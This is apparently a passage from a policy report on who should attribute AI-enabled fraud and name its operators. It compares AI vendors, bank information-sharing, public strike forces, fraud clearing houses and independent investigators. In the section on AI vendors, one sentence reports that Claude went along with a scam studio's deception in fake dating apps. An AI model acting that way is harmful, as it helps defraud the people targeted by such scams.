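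How far an attribution can be checked or challenged depends on who makes it. A British bank customer can complain to an ombudsman. A banned ChatGPT user can appeal but may never learn the reason for the ban, and an honest customer of RedVDS would have had little recourse when its machines disappeared. NRK's editor required the reporters to put their findings to the scammer x66, but no editor checks the findings of an anonymous forum user. A judge examines police evidence if the case reaches court.

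### Three jobs that one body need not do

Attribution involves linking activity, naming a person, and publishing the name or acting on it. Different organisations can do these jobs, as shown by a case published in 2026 by the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house through which organisations share traces of fraud. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) supplied 87 email addresses and four web addresses. From these, Google's staff found nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026). Google then sent the NCA a criminal referral, and the NCA is working with police in West Africa to pursue suspects.

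Google did the linking, which needed records of a huge number of accounts. It left naming the operators and making any arrests to the police. This description comes from the exchange itself and includes no mention of arrests and no count of honest users who lost accounts by mistake.

A mistake in linking usually means someone loses an account, which an appeal can restore. It is therefore reasonable for many companies to do the linking quickly and in parallel. Naming a person takes identity records and the power to check them. Publishing a name or arresting someone can do lasting damage, so that decision should belong to someone who has to hear the accused person's side.

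Microsoft did all three jobs in the RaccoonO365 case, and the Nigerian police later cleared the man it had named. If Microsoft had left the last job to the police, they could have checked the exchange's identity records against Microsoft's evidence before the name became public. But handovers take time, and an AI vendor may delete a gang's messages in the meantime. Splitting the jobs therefore works only if whoever does the linking also saves the evidence.

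### Building it into AI vendors

AI companies already do some of the work of attribution themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wants governments to provide clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing of what they find, both between AI developers and with other industries (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

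The best argument for having AI vendors do the attribution is that only they can see the prompts. A vendor that identifies one gang's habits can also search for them across all its accounts, which a detective with a single warrant can't do.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are unique to frontier AI, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. Most AI-enabled fraud is an old crime done faster, so it may fall outside those terms. Much of the Forum's work has concerned biological and cyber risks, but it has also helped notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat reports, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Those reports include scams. The Forum also plans to try sharing with AI companies that aren't members,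 according to its *Progress Update*. Companies could choose to use the channel to share indicators of fraud.

The AI companies have cooperated quickly when their own business was at risk. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced they would share information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). A romance scammer who pays for a subscription doesn't threaten their revenue in the same way. But Anthropic did send details of GTG-15001, the studio behind the fake dating apps, to the other companies whose models the studio had used, so the commercial motive isn't the only one.

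The strongest objection is that vendors choose which misuse to publish. A company can describe the scams it caught and leave out those that ran undisturbed for a year. It also chooses whom to name. Anthropic named the competitors it accused of copying Claude, but not the GTG-15001 studio. There may be good reasons for the difference, but outsiders can't check them. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had played along with the studio's deception, which a company interested only in good publicity would have left out.

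Voluntary promises to governments don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall public safety. A gang using an ordinary model to translate romance scam messages would fall far short of that threshold.

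Governments could require AI vendors to report organised fraud, much as American banks report suspicious transactions. American online services already have to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, though they don't have to search for it. Fraud is harder to recognise, and a vendor that feared a penalty would probably report many people who had only asked for help with an affectionate message. The duty should therefore apply to clusters of accounts, not single conversations. Requiring every vendor to publish the same few figures each year would also help, such as the number of scam clusters it found, the number it referred to the police and the number of bans it reversed. Neither requirement would help with fraud that uses open-weight models.

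### Relying on banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, favours more information sharing between banks. In its 2026 review of Singapore, it recommended expanding COSMIC, a platform that the country's central bank launched in April 2024. Six large banks use COSMIC to warn each other about customers who show several signs of financial crime.

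According to Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 accounts in its first year, or about 16 per bank per month, and helped detect two suspicious networks. The networks are more relevant to attribution, because a single bank sees only its own part of a network.

COSMIC has not been a tool against consumer scams, however. It covers three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. A gang that collects money through a shell company might appear in it, but one that uses students' personal accounts probably wouldn't. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reported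 in August that the platform would admit more banks and cover more risks over the next two years. Fintech News Singapore adds that the central bank wants to avoid "undue de-risking", where banks drop customers who have done nothing wrong.

The strongest objection to relying on banks is that their evidence tends to lead only to money mules. Singapore has opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, and Sun reports that most were low-level mule cases connected to online fraud. FATF found that this limited the pursuit of bigger networks.

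A case in Singapore shows what it takes to get further. In August 2023 police arrested ten foreigners with links to organised crime, including scams and online gambling, and the authorities seized about S$3 billion in assets. A task force had worked on the case for 18 months, and the police sent 33 informal requests to ten jurisdictions. All ten of those arrested went to prison. Another 15 people who had left the country gave up about S$1.85 billion in exchange for the withdrawal of the Interpol notices against them. Banks held much of the evidence, but nine financial institutions paid penalties for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, so banks could not be relied on alone to detect such crime.

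The EU is also expanding the role of banks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the recipient's account, which can stop an impostor posing as a known supplier. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks and other covered businesses form partnerships to share information about suspicious customers.

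The payment services regulation that EU negotiators agreed on in November 2025 goes further, although its duties take effect only after a transition period. Payment firms will have to share information about fraud, and online platforms that knowingly leave fraudulent content up can become liable to firms that refund the victims. That would give platforms a financial reason to look for scammers, as British refunds do for banks. AI vendors don't seem to have a comparable liability.

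### Funding public agencies

Only the state can force a bank in its territory to hand over records and then arrest the person named in them. The United States and Britain have both put new money or staff into this work.

The US Scam Center Strike Force, which began work in November 2025, brings together prosecutors, the FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies to target the leaders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In April 2026 it announced charges against the alleged Chinese bosses of a compound in Myanmar (Justice Department, *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*). In September it and the Treasury moved against Xinbi Guarantee, a marketplace for scammers, and the Strike Force restrained $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day (Justice Department, *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace*,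 2026). By 24 November it had restrained a total of $1.08 billion (Justice Department, *Scam Center Strike Force*).

Prosecutors in San Diego have also charged alleged managers and recruiters of scam compounds, after an operation with police in Dubai and Thailand that led to at least 276 arrests (IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*). If the charges hold up, cases like these reach the organisers, whom no AI vendor has publicly named.

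The Strike Force has also worked with companies in two "disruption weeks". It convened the first in Washington in May. Investigators gave the companies specific targets, and the companies voluntarily searched their own records and closed accounts. Britain's NCA hosted the second in London in October, and the Strike Force was one of many agencies that took part.

| | May 2026, Southeast Asia | October 2026, West Africa |
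|---|---|---|
| Accounts disrupted | More than 1.4 million | More than 3.7 million, including groups and pages |
| Money | More than $3.8 million frozen | More than $11 million that could be frozen |
| Arrests | 7 | 28 |
| Leads | Several scammers and platforms referred to US authorities | More than 30 leads on scam centres |

The figures in *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (IRS, 2026) and *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) work out to about 200,000 accounts per arrest in May and 130,000 in October. The ratio is crude, because a gang can open thousands of spare accounts and a lead may produce arrests a year later. But companies clearly link accounts much faster than the police can identify the people behind them.

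Matthew Floyd, an FBI official, made the same point about money. "Identifying the assets is the easy part," he told reporters, and the harder part is building enough evidence to seize them legally. The October operation also freed 117 trafficking victims. OpenAI took part in October but was not among the companies listed in May, and Anthropic is on neither list.

The Justice Department (2026) reported that its prosecutors had acted in more than 400 scam cases against more than 800 defendants since 6 March. These figures include extraditions, verdicts and sentences as well as new charges, so investigators probably knew of many of the defendants before March. They also include scams that didn't use AI. In the same announcement, the FBI director credited a separate operation with seizing nearly $17 billion in illicit funds, about 16 times the Strike Force's total. Most of the difference may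 come from a single case, in which prosecutors sought forfeiture in October 2025 of about $15 billion in bitcoin from the alleged head of a Cambodian conglomerate. Either way, the amount seized is a poor measure of how many frauds the government can attribute.

Britain's new fraud strategy, published in March 2026, commits more than £250 million over three years, according to K&L Gates' *UK Government's Fraud Strategy Framework 2026 to 2029* (2026). About £31 million of that is for an Online Crime Centre, where police and intelligence officers are to work with specialists from banks, mobile networks and technology companies. The centre was due to start in April 2026 and will later join a planned National Police Service. It doesn't seem to have published results yet. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks it could be effective at disrupting fraud because it addresses the problem of useful information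 being scattered across different organisations.

The money, roughly £83 million a year, is small next to the annual cost of fraud, which The Paypers' *UK government launches Online Crime Centre in new fraud strategy* puts at more than £14 billion. The article also estimates that over two-thirds of scams originate abroad. Prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015 (EMM Legal's *Fraud Strategy 2026–2029 Announced*).

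The main objection to leaving attribution to public agencies is that they can pursue only a tiny fraction of frauds, and they choose which. An ordinary victim may get nothing. US Senator Maggie Hassan described a constituent whose mother lost $80,000 to people impersonating the FBI. He gathered the evidence himself and sent it to the bank and to law enforcement, including the real FBI, but struggled to get help. According to Capitol Releases, no FBI official promised to contact him until Hassan raised the case at a hearing. Hassan also criticised poor coordination between local police, whom victims often approach first, and federal efforts such as the Strike Force.

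### Running a shared clearing house

Supporters of a clearing house point out that each company sees a different part of the same scam, as PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* explains. In the survey the title refers to, 91% called sharing across borders essential, but most existing platforms are domestic.

The Global Signal Exchange is the most ambitious attempt to fix this. Oxford Information Labs, a British research organisation, owns the nonprofit, which Google helped found. Members share signals such as web addresses, domains, network addresses and emails. The exchange has grown to 1.2 billion signals since its launch in January 2025, according to SecurityBrief US. Cifas, which runs Britain's database of suspected fraud, has joined. In May 2026 the exchange was still in talks with major banks and payment companies, so it lacked most of the organisations that hold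 verified names.

The number of signals is a poor measure of how useful they are. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveyed 12 private exchanges in the United States, including this one, and concluded that none had all the data needed to follow a scam from beginning to end. Only four worked across industries. Some companies had paid to join but then neither contributed data nor answered requests, apparently because of legal worries. There is also no standard way to measure results. Zelle and Plaid, whose names are on three of the 12 exchanges, helped fund the work, but the findings are unflattering to the industry.

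The researchers sorted the exchanges' data into seven types, including phone numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and identity checks, but not records from AI vendors. An AI company could still send the email and network addresses of banned accounts, but the receiving companies would not learn what the accounts had been doing.

The most serious objection to a clearing house is that it can also spread mistakes. Suppose Ben, the mule who thought he was a payments agent, has an account at a bank that reports his email address as a sign of fraud. Forty companies receive the report and ten close his accounts. Each closure then looks like a separate reason to suspect him, although all ten came from one report. Ben can't appeal to the clearing house if he doesn't know it has his address. A clearing house should therefore record where each signal came from, let it expire, and pass corrections to everyone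 who received it. Keeping people's names out would limit the damage further.

One of the 12 exchanges in the Aspen survey, the Industry Traceback Group, traces illegal phone calls. When someone reports a call, the group asks each phone company which company passed it the call, until the trace reaches the caller's provider. Each company discloses only what the next step requires. A similar system for AI-enabled fraud would reveal less about innocent people than a shared database. But when a worker copies a message by hand from ChatGPT to WhatsApp, no network carries it between them, so the trace would stop there unless both accounts shared a phone number, payment card or device.

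Exchanges can also act for victims in court. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations, joined Microsoft as a plaintiff in a 2026 lawsuit against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service. More than 100 of its members had fallen for the service's phishing, according to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026). In June, Google also worked with the FBI and phone companies on its lawsuit against the Outsider phishing kit. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) reports that Google wanted a court order letting companies and police jointly seize domains or freeze accounts.

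### Supporting independent investigators

Amateurs and journalists can follow cases across borders when nobody else has chosen to investigate. PITG's proposal for a journalists' protocol on open-source evidence would teach people to preserve evidence and look for reasons they might be wrong. Hassan's constituent had already done the work and needed somewhere useful to send it. A channel for outside evidence would need staff to read submissions, confirm receipt and tell senders whether another investigation is already under way.

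Legal protection is harder to design because investigators need it for two different things. The first is gathering evidence. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. A similar policy for fraud investigations could reassure people such as mnemonic's researchers, who entered the chat room where scammers received stolen card numbers. It wouldn't protect them from lawsuits or from prosecutors in other countries, and it should not cover someone who breaks into a suspect's email.

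The second is publishing. Wealthy fraudsters can use lawsuits to silence a journalist even when the story is true. An EU directive that member states had to write into national law by May 2026 lets courts quickly dismiss plainly unfounded lawsuits of this kind in cross-border cases. This protects accurate reporting while still letting people sue if a journalist names them by mistake. Complete immunity for anyone who exposes a scammer would take away that right, including from strangers whose photographs romance scammers had stolen.

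### Who should publish the name

Private naming of fraud operators has benefits. Other companies can search their records for the named person, as they could after the US government named Funnull's alleged administrator. Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139 prompted members of the network to inform on one another, although they did so before Microsoft had published any names. NRK's exposure of Darcula's developer took his phishing kit offline for a while.

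A person whom a company names in a lawsuit on the other side of the world may have no practical way to mount a defence. NRK put its findings to the developer before publication and withheld most of his surname. A company suing for control of a website has no duty to show the same restraint.

American judges could easily reduce the risk of naming the wrong person, because they can already invite an independent lawyer to argue a point that nobody else in the case will argue. When a defendant is absent, that lawyer could ask whether the email address might be stolen, whether anyone has checked the payment records, and how the evidence would differ if the company had the wrong man. The court could shut down the domains in the meantime, since that doesn't depend on the answers. The main drawback is that the name would become public some weeks later.

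Companies can also leave it to prosecutors to name suspects publicly, as Microsoft did with the Storm-2139 suspect in Illinois. If the police find that Microsoft was wrong, the accusation need not become public.
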